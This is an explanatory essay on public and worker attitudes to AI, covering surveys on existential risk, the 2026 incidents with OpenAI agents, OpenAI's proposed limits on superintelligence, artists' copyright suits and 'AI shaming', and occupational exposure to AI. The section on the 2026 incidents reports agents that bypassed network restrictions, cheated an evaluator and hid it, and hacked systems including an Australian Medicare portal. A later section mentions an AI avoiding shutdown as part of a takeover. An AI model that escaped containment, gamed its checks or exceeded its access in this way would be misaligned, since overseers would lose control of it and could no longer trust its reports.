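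Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers for their views. In response to an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos that are already circulating. According to Grace, the London survey had a response rate of only 4%.

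Samples of volunteers are much less reliable than either. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Asking AI systems also adds little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 models, but they learn from what people have written, so their answers are not independent evidence.

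The newest detailed forecasts date from May and June 2026. For Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They did so for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

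| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 5% from 2023, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and people could lose control of their future without mass deaths. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events decades ahead.

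The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters are a better test of the panic theory. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. If the public were panicking about AI disasters, its estimate should have been higher than the experts'.

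Researchers have also become more willing to support restrictions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. However, a researcher could support this because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of its controls and caused trouble in the outside world. In 2023 people who called warnings about AI escaping human control science fiction could still point out that no AI system had done this.

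Between May and July, agents in the company's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes this account from the first brief of an international scientific panel on AI.

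Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June an OpenAI agent hacked a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the delay as "way too long" but called the direct effects minor.

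In September, President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change.

A hoax requires people to spread a story they know to be false, but the employees' statements suggest that many of them believe it. Trump's other objection, that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down, is more serious, but it concerns the drawbacks of acting on the warnings, not whether they are true. Trump seems to have persuaded few Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight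 in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll published the same month, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

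Any such agreement needs a common measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions.

In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for worrying about a technology he is building. The joke is fair, but OpenAI could not stop its competitors by slowing down on its own. The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity as long as it is not binding. Anthropic's announcement on the same day is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company accepted a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, mainly to improve security and alignment.

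### Do limited incidents support the fear of extinction?

People who see the 2026 incidents as a warning of catastrophe argue that both would have the same cause. An agent that treats a security barrier as an obstacle to its task may still do so when it is far more capable, and the damage in 2026 was small partly because the agents' abilities were limited. OpenAI also had strong reasons to contain its agents and still failed.

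Skeptics answer that hacking a statistics portal is very far from killing everyone, which would require an AI system to gain resources, avoid being shut down and defeat every government that tried to stop it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman also doubts that AI will improve itself beyond human control. He argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the early results on self-improving systems do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Small failures also give people a chance to respond, and some of the 2026 forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

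The incidents should raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction only to the extent that they are more likely if AI is on course to escape control for good than if it isn't. Suppose someone started with a 5% probability of extinction, or odds of 1 to 19. If the incidents were twice as likely in the dangerous case, the odds would become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If they were equally likely in both cases, the probability would stay at 5%. Software that goes too far in carrying out its instructions could cause such breaches in either case, so the right figure is probably closer to 5%. Although the incidents are strong evidence that companies can lose control of particular agents, they are only weak evidence that humanity will die out.

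### Is concern reasonable if nobody knows the probability?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that no objective probability of catastrophe is available and that individual estimates range from practically zero to 99.9%, but argues that experts' estimates deserve serious attention.

Even the low estimates are enough to make the case for concern. The slow scenario's 2% chance of losing a tenth of the world's eight billion people means an expected loss of at least 16 million lives. If everyone died, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so waiting for proof would be a poor policy. Grace adds that doing nothing also relies on a guess about the future.

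The best argument on the other side is that a precaution should be judged by how much it lowers the risk, and that precautions can also lead to deaths. Suppose a six-month pause would lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could soon prevent 5% of those deaths, the delay would lead to 1.5 million deaths. If the pause lowered the risk by 0.1 points instead, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, far more than the delay would lose. But nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell whether a pause would lower it by 0.01 or 0.1 points.

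This objection is strong against burdensome precautions but much weaker against concern itself. A risk that the median expert puts at between 2% and 10% this century deserves concern even if those estimates are several times too high. Even a much lower probability would justify lighter measures, such as the permanent access to laboratories that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators in September 2026. A long international halt requires better evidence that the danger is large and that the halt would reduce it. None of these surveys supports certainty of doom, and such certainty would not excuse violence such as the attack on Altman's home.

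## Artists, writers and the shaming of AI users

Artists and writers began organizing against generative AI soon after it reached the public. Companies had trained models on their work without asking or paying them, then sold those models in competition with them. Some also condemn people who only use AI, including colleagues and amateurs. Their complaint against the companies looks like a reasonable response to harm, but their treatment of users may have more to do with protecting their professions.

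### The Hollywood strikes

In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118. Both unions saw AI as a potentially existential threat, though they also wanted better pay from streaming, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (Reynolds, 2023).

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract requires studios to disclose when material they give a writer comes from AI, and forbids them from making writers use it, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. It does not ban AI, and writers may use it if the studio agrees. The union placed these restrictions on employers, which fits the economic version of the class explanation better than the status version. A union that mainly wanted to keep AI users out of the profession would have tried to stop its own members from using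 the tools.

In 2026 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the writers' union, the WGA, both signed four-year contracts without a strike. Under the actors' contract, producers may use an AI performer only if it adds "significant additional value" over a live actor (Dalton, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*). More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the deal, but only about 19% of those eligible voted. The writers kept their earlier protections, and the WGA reports that studios must now notify it when they license scripts for training commercial AI.

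The guarantees may have softened the unions' opposition, as the economic version predicts, though the unions may also have been reluctant to go through another long strike. Writers have not accepted AI being trained on their work without payment. "We refuse to allow AI to steal our work", one of the writers' union's AI committee chairs told its magazine, Written By.

### Copyright suits

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Whether this covers AI training was still unsettled in November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that two rulings from June 2025 depended heavily on the facts of each case. One judge accepted Anthropic's use of books for training but not its permanent library of pirated copies, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion,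 or about $3,000 per book. The other judge ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown that its models hurt their sales. He suggested that other writers might win by showing that AI floods the market with competing works.

Authors disagree about this "market dilution" argument. The Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, told a court that the argument contradicts copyright principles. The group warns in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) that judges would not confine such a rule to AI, so it could also hurt authors who build on earlier books.

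Most of the large cases will take years. Artists filed the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023, and the judge has moved a key hearing to September 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026)). The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books is due in May 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)). A ruling may come sooner in the authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, because both sides have finished their written arguments on fair use (Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026)). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

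Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing the image generator Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an arrangement under which Midjourney must copy its training images and videos into storage that the studios' lawyers control. Disney has no middle-class status to lose, yet its complaint is much the same as a freelance illustrator's. Whether the complaint is sound doesn't depend on the motives of the people who make it.

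### "Slop" and false accusations

The word "slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI, became so common that Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year for 2025. Readers have a practical reason to dislike slop, since they have to spend time working out which pictures, reviews and articles are worth their attention. But critics also mock the people who produce it. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, points out that many of these people are small entrepreneurs in poorer countries, and that journalists like to display their ungrammatical prompts.

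People also falsely accuse others of using AI. Sarkar describes a clothing company that publicly accused one of its artists of selling it AI-assisted work. After critics called this a witch hunt, the company asked the artist for proof of manual work, then apologized and paid compensation. In a 2023 study that Sarkar cites, AI detectors also wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5% of those by native speakers.

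### Sarkar's argument

Advait Sarkar is a researcher at Microsoft, which sells AI tools to office workers. He uses "AI shaming" as a general term for six kinds of behavior, which differ in their target and in whether anyone has confirmed that AI was involved:

| | Aimed at a person | Aimed at the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI use confirmed | Shaming: condemning someone for using AI | Hard blaming: attributing flaws in the work to AI |
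| AI use unconfirmed | Allegation: condemning someone on suspicion | Soft blaming: suggesting that AI may explain the flaws |
| No AI use | Slur: belittling someone's ability by comparing their work to AI's | Disparagement: calling the work no better than AI's |

Sarkar then sorts the reasons people give into three groups. Some are social, such as lost jobs, the energy AI uses and the unpaid use of people's work. Others are technical, such as the claims that AI only predicts the next word, makes errors and can't go beyond its training data. The rest concern creativity, which critics say requires humanity, struggle or expertise. Sarkar does not try to refute any of these reasons and grants that they may be true.

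But he thinks a deeper motive lies behind them, one the shamers may not be aware of. Knowledge workers, such as lawyers, academics and writers, value their professional identity partly because few people can have it. AI lets people without the same education produce similar work. Shaming these people is boundary work, because it marks their output as illegitimate and discourages others from trying to enter the profession.

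As evidence of the threat, Sarkar cites research that found occupations requiring long preparation were more exposed to AI than those with lower entry barriers, such as dishwashing. He also cites the economist David Autor, who argues that AI could let more people do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. To show that professionals respond as a group, he uses interviews with young game developers, in which artists worried about the community of artists as well as themselves.

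Sarkar extends the argument to formal rules. He compares university AI policies with sumptuary laws, which restricted clothing by rank. Henry VIII, for example, forbade men below the rank of knight to wear crimson or blue velvet. Such laws became necessary once people of lower rank could get the same cloth. Universities say they are protecting integrity, but Sarkar thinks they are also protecting the market value of their credentials.

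He concedes that people could use the charge of classism to dismiss real objections to AI, and that shaming may be the only protest available to people whose work the companies have used. He leaves open how to tell justified criticism from classism.

That gap is a serious weakness because, if the motive can be unconscious, an illustrator who says she only wants payment for her work doesn't count against the theory. Sarkar also relies on examples he selected, largely essays and social media posts, and says a fuller analysis would need a larger collection of shaming episodes. To be testable, the theory has to predict who will shame whom. If it is right, professionals should be more hostile than other people, direct their hostility at outsiders, and remain hostile even if companies pay for training data.

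### The National Novel Writing Month dispute

National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, was a yearly challenge to write 50,000 words in November. Chris Baty started it in 1999, and at its height hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Anyone could join, and participants reported their own success.

In 2023 the nonprofit that ran the NaNoWriMo novel-writing challenge told participants that they could use AI, though having ChatGPT write the whole novel would defeat the purpose. At the end of August 2024 it declared that "categorical condemnation" of AI "has classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is 'Classist and Ableist'* reported. The statement argued that some writers can't afford human editors and that others need help because of a disability or limited education. It added that publishers offer fewer contracts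 to underrepresented minorities, who may then have to pay to publish their own work.

At least four members of the nonprofit's writers' board resigned. The science fiction news site File 770 (2024) noted that a new sponsor sold writing software with AI features. The nonprofit added a paragraph acknowledging "bad actors in the AI space" and eventually announced that it was neutral.

Cass Morris, one of those who resigned, explained why in Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024). Morris's books were in a training dataset, and companies had used them without consent or payment. Morris added that nobody needed AI for lack of money, because critique groups and online advice were free. Coleman's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war* quotes the fantasy author C. L. Polk, who is disabled, objecting that the nonprofit was "basically asserting that disabled people don't have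 what it takes".

Some of this looks like boundary work. Morris put "authors" in quotation marks when referring to people who use AI, said they deserved shame, and contrasted them with romance, independent and fan fiction writers, who "work at their craft". The board members were published authors criticizing people who mostly were not.

But Morris based the boundary on effort and did not require a degree, a publisher or an income. Most of the writers it included had no professional standing to protect. Morris also insisted that unpublished writing has value and wanted more people to learn to write. Polk belonged to one of the groups that the statement claimed to defend. The dispute therefore supports Sarkar's claim that writers mark boundaries, but not his claim that they do so to keep less privileged people out.

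The nonprofit closed in 2025, but the AI dispute was only one of its troubles. Its interim director blamed a six-year decline in participation, and Reactor reports that money problems and complaints about child safety predated its statement on AI.

### What artists and translators earn

Sarkar's description of knowledge workers as a privileged class fits corporate lawyers much better than novelists. According to an Authors Guild survey, the median full-time author in the United States earned $10,000 from books in 2022. Low earnings do not rule out boundary work, since people with little money may guard their status more carefully. But low earnings do make it harder to dismiss fear of losing income as anxiety about privilege.

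AI has probably already reduced some illustrators' and translators' incomes. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed nearly 800 of its members in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, while 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work were presumably more likely to answer, so these figures may be too high for the professions as a whole.

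Freelance platform records provide evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Freelancers in writing-related occupations won about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less per month than the trend in less exposed occupations would predict. They found similar effects for image work after the release of image generators. A good record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best ones lost more. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Both studies cover an early period, when models were far weaker than in 2026, so they probably understate today's losses.

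AI did not cause all of the decline in creative incomes. Professional authors in Britain had a median income from writing of £12,330 in 2006 and £7,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Translators were losing work to Google Translate long before chatbots. Handloom weavers' wages were also falling years before steam looms spread. Artists exaggerate when they blame AI for everything they have lost, but they have good evidence that it is taking work from them.

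### How people judge work made with AI

Many people say they would think less of a work if they learned that AI had made it. In a survey described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, participants imagined finding out that AI had generated their favorite work of art without any human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, while 32% said nothing would change.

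This reaction extends beyond professionals. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) found a stronger bias against AI art among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Such people may feel that AI threatens their view of humanity, whatever their occupation. *Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents* reports on workshops with teenagers in rural South Africa. All of them preferred the pictures they had made with Midjourney to those in an existing health app. Yet most of the teenagers, who had no professional status to defend and had just enjoyed using the tool, considered it morally unacceptable to make pictures with AI because artists could lose out.

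The neuroscientist Ionela Bara tested whether learning how AI art is made changes people's views of it. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* describes three experiments, each with 100 participants. In one, everyone saw AI images in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla, and half also read a short text explaining that such systems learn from large collections of art labeled with artists' names. These readers found the images just as attractive but less morally acceptable, especially as a source of money or prestige. In another experiment, hearing that some of the art had been exhibited, sold or praised didn't make informed participants more accepting. People who had read no explanation showed no strong automatic preference for human art.

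People objected more to AI art after learning something true and relevant about the training process. This fits a reasonable response better than a mostly reflexive one, which the information should have changed little. The samples were small, though, and participants may have guessed the expected answer from a text that drew attention to artists' names.

In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues showed 774 British participants identical paintings with different accounts of how someone had made them. Participants gave AI users more credit when told that the AI had learned from the users' own past work, but did not find the paintings more beautiful. They may have cared whose work went into the model. However, only someone who is already an artist can train a model this way, so the result could also reflect respect for professional status.

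Disclosure can also hurt workers outside the arts. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) found that people judged employees who used AI lazier and less competent than employees who got other kinds of help. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who didn't use AI themselves avoided candidates who did, while managers who frequently used it preferred them. Both groups were managers, so the division was between users and non-users within the same class, where Sarkar's theory would have predicted more solidarity.

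### Is the opposition moral?

Someone who opposes AI on moral grounds may not care how useful it is. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes surveys of representative samples of Americans on several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said that they would object whatever the consequences, and that the use was wrong everywhere and even in small amounts. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits.

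Sydney Scott and colleagues had found much the same attitude among opponents of genetically modified food. To see whether moralizing AI affects behavior, the researchers in the AI study contacted some participants again 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with a 42% drop in AI use.

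Boundary work explains these results poorly. One general attitude accounted for opinions about all the uses in the surveys, so people who condemned AI art also tended to condemn AI companions, which threaten few professions. Opponents usually gave practical reasons. This supports Sarkar's suspicion that stated reasons are incomplete, but it does not show that the unstated reason is class. Moral panic fits better, although attitudes that still predict behavior after 573 days are not very volatile.

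The findings most undermine the idea that committed opponents are responding to evidence, because these opponents say that no evidence of benefits would change their minds. But ignoring benefits can be reasonable. Someone who opposes theft will not approve of it because the thief put the money to good use. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, argues in the newsletter Speak Now Regret Later that moral judgments should respond to evidence about consequences. His coauthor Oldemburgo de Mello grants that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is.

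Most people do weigh benefits. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each participant rated 12 of them and marked whether they were risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. The 91% figure is probably inflated, because people who dislike a use may also call it risky or dishonest. When the researchers corrected for this by giving supporters' and opponents' descriptions equal weight, the five qualities still predicted 47%.

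Dishonesty mattered for both personal and organizational uses, which suggests a simpler reason for some of the shaming. People may resent a writer who passes off a chatbot's text as her own, as they would any other deception. Researchers could separate these motives by varying whether the writer discloses her use of AI and whether the AI company paid the authors whose books it used for training. If disclosure and payment removed the hostility, the objection would be to deception and unpaid work. If only professionals remained hostile, that would support Sarkar's argument much more strongly than his current evidence does.

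## Workers: who expects to lose from AI

Illustrators and translators have good evidence that AI is taking work from them, but they are a tiny part of the workforce. If the economic version of the class explanation is right, people in every occupation who expect AI to cut their pay or take their job should oppose it, and those who expect to gain should welcome it.

### How researchers measure exposure

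Researchers usually identify threatened workers by their occupational exposure. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, explain an index by Eloundou and colleagues, whose estimate about 80% of American workers Vice exaggerated in its headline. Human raters and GPT-4 went through a standard list of tasks for each occupation. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. If the model would need additional software to do that, the task counts half:

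exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share that need additional software

Suppose a paralegal has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need additional software. The score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

That score measures how much time AI could save, so it doesn't mean that half of all paralegals will lose their jobs. Saving time can help workers or replace them. If AI halves the time that ten market analysts need for each report, and cheaper reports bring in twice as many orders, all ten keep their jobs and may earn more. If orders rise by only 20%, the firm needs six analysts. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) notes that many highly exposed occupations will probably grow, but any such projection depends on a guess about how employers will use the saved time.

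The workers most exposed to AI are mostly educated and well paid. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the highly exposed, and construction laborers and nursing aides among the least exposed. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) placed 5,784 British workers on an exposure scale from 0 to 100, and graduates ranked 25 points higher than people whose highest qualification was from secondary school.

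*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures of AI exposure and finds that exposure clearly rises with salary in the four newest but not in the other two, from 2017 and 2018. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 measure rated whole jobs by how much creativity, social skill and dexterity they required. A researcher who used it to test the class explanation would look for threatened workers in different occupations than one who used a newer measure. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* warns that exposure scores depend on assumptions, such as how researchers divide a job into tasks.

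### Expected winners and losers in Europe

Green, Grant and colleagues asked a representative sample in Great Britain how they expected AI to affect their own work (*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, 2025). Among workers, 24% expected to lose, 10% expected to gain, and about two-thirds expected neither.

These expectations correlated with the experts' exposure scores, so workers seem to have some idea of what AI can do in their occupation. But the scores did not fully explain the expectations, which also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector. A 60-year-old accountant at a city council and a 30-year-old accountant at a start-up have the same exposure score, although the younger one has decades more in which AI could change the job.

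In more recent British figures, graduates are more likely than non-graduates to fear being replaced by AI. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,000 adults, including 1,215 workers. Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) reports that 45% of graduate workers worried that AI would replace their own job, compared with 34% of non-graduates. But 69% of the public worried about the wider economic damage from job losses, and this did not vary by education.

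Lall (2026) gives a more optimistic account of exposed workers in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Using observational data from Western Europe and original experiments, Lall argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive, and so to improve their pay and job prospects. If they expect these gains to outweigh the risk of replacement, exposure should reduce their interest in redistribution. Lall found that workers in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right.

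The political result is the opposite of what Frey observed in American communities with many industrial robots, where Donald Trump made his largest gains. A correlation between occupation and votes would be weak evidence by itself, because exposed workers earn more on average and well-paid people tended to oppose redistribution long before chatbots existed. The experiments are therefore an important part of Lall's case.

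Lall's optimistic workers and the anxious British graduates may be the same kind of people. A lawyer can expect AI to raise her income over the next few years and still worry that it will eventually replace her. Timing could also help explain the difference, because Lall had already reported the main findings in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), before the agents of 2026 could complete long tasks on their own.

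In Green and colleagues' survey, people who expected to lose from AI supported redistribution about as much as those who expected to gain, although the two groups differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. If people judged AI policy only by their own prospects, those who expected to lose should have been much more supportive of redistribution.

### The income gap in the United States

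The clearest American evidence of a class divide is a June 2026 Ipsos poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor calls a liberal group. Semafor reports that four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) instead attributes the 19% figure to workers with a high school education. The two groups may have given the same answer, or someone may have mixed them up. The divide by education is at least as large, since 46% of workers with a college degree expected an improvement.

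The sponsor's politics probably did not affect who took part, since Ipsos drew the 1,533 respondents from its probability-based panel. But they could have affected the questions and the summary. One question in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) offered only two descriptions of AI at work, and 67% chose the description of it as eliminating jobs and putting workers under greater pressure, rather than as freeing up time from repetitive tasks. Groundwork's summary also compares the 51% who thought AI would only or mostly benefit owners and executives with the 6% who thought it would benefit workers, but omits the 27% who expected both to benefit equally.

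Answers about people's own jobs were more balanced. Among all employed respondents, 34% expected AI to improve their job, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less satisfying, 6% expected it to replace them and 34% expected no effect.

Workers earning under $50,000 stand out because few of them expect to gain from AI. 10% expected AI to replace them and a little over 20% expected it to make their job worse, which together is hardly more than the 30% of all employed respondents who expected one or the other. If Semafor's figure of 19% for low earners who expect to gain is right, roughly half of low earners expected no effect or skipped the question.

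Many low-paid workers who don't expect to benefit from AI are probably being realistic. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that about half of workers earning $100,000 or more use AI at least a few times a month, compared with a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. A cleaner whose work a chatbot can't do has little reason to expect help from one or to fear it, so expecting no benefit from AI is different from being hostile to it.

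Two-thirds of respondents expected AI to make work worse for workers in general, and the share was similar at every level of income and education. Many of them think AI will improve their own jobs, so expected personal loss can't explain this view.

### Rank within a firm

People in the same occupation can have very different amounts of control over AI. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) argues that this control determines who benefits. A senior partner in a law firm and a junior associate have the same occupational exposure to AI, but the partner helps decide whether to buy an AI system and use it in place of associates. The paper also mentions executives who told employees to train the AI agents meant to replace them.

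Keum and Wang tested the idea on reviews from Glassdoor, a website where more than 12 million employees have anonymously described the "pros" and "cons" of their workplaces. They estimated each reviewer's seniority from their job title. Their strictest comparison included only people in the same firm, year and occupation, so differences between a bank and a hospital, or between programmers and accountants, could not explain the result.

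Senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior employees did when listing the advantages of their workplace, and wrote about it more positively. They connected it with strategy, innovation and productivity, while junior employees connected it with skills, careers, culture and relations with colleagues. Seniority explained at least as much of the variation in how often employees mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to AI did.

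Because junior employees may be unhappier about everything, Keum and Wang compared the sentences about AI with the rest of the same review. Seniority still made a difference. But people choose whether to post a review, and those who write about AI may have unusually strong feelings about it. References to outsourcing and older forms of automation also varied with rank, so part of the divide is about who holds power at work and would exist without AI.

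In other surveys, too, people in more senior roles were more confident. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes a survey of 5,875 American workers by the Society for Human Resource Management. It found that 61% of respondents trusted senior leaders who talk about AI, but only 47% of those without management duties did. In the King's College London survey, 49% of senior business decision-makers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, compared with 21% of workers.

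Many employers share the workers' suspicion. In a King's College London survey, 58% of workers and 51% of employers expected companies to invest the money they save through AI in more AI rather than hire people for new roles.

### Why Democrats use AI more and judge it more harshly

Democrats' views of AI are hard to explain if people who benefit from AI are more favorable to it. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democratic workers and 22.5% of Republican workers used AI at least weekly, according to Bloom and Makridis. Yet in the October 2026 poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society.

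Bloom and Makridis analyzed 34,749 responses that Gallup collected from 17,369 workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. But 57% of the Democratic responses came from college graduates, compared with 30% of the Republican ones, and graduates tend to have jobs in which AI is useful. Once they controlled for education, the gap fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people within the same broad occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI frequently.

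Democrats use AI more than Republicans overall, despite their harsher opinion of it, because of the jobs they have. In similar jobs, they use it slightly less than Republicans, which fits that opinion. Bloom and Makridis didn't measure opinions of AI in general, so they can't show that dislike causes the lower use.

Fear of losing one's job also doesn't explain why Democrats judge AI more harshly than Republicans do. Similar shares of Democrats (14.1%) and Republicans (13.1%) said technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Democrats must have other reasons, such as their opinion of AI's owners or of the government that is supposed to regulate it.

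### The laptop class or lower earners?

In September, Fortune (2026) argued that AI has so far rewarded "almost exactly the people who were already winning", disputing a common belief that the "credentialed, salaried, laptop class" has the most to lose from it. Workers' own expectations partly support both views.

The best evidence that office workers are more afraid comes from Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The next table compares it with the British and American surveys:

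| Survey in 2026 | Expectation about own job | Better-placed group | Worse-placed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London, April | Worried that AI will replace it | Graduates: 45% | Non-graduates: 34% |
| Jacobs, June–July | AI at least somewhat likely to replace it within ten years | White-collar: 40% | Manual and service: 29% |
| Groundwork and Ipsos, June | AI will replace it | High-wage: 5% | Under $50,000: 10% |
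| Groundwork and Ipsos, June | AI will improve it | $100,000 or more: about 40% | Under $50,000: 19% |

The white-collar figure in Jacobs's survey is probably somewhat too high. The Indian participants were unusually anxious about automation, and 84% of them had white-collar jobs because online surveys in India mostly reach educated city dwellers. But the British survey's results are in the same direction.

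The American poll seems to contradict both, most likely because Ipsos made respondents choose a single outcome. An engineer who sees a 30% chance of replacement and a 70% chance of a better job would choose "improve", although she might tell Jacobs that replacement was somewhat likely. Educated workers see both more risk and more opportunity, so they look anxious or optimistic depending on which one a pollster asks about.

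Wording also has a large effect on the overall level of fear. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Two months later, 53% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The second question covers several people and measures fear, which can be reasonable even when job loss is unlikely. According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), the fear was about equally common at every level of education.

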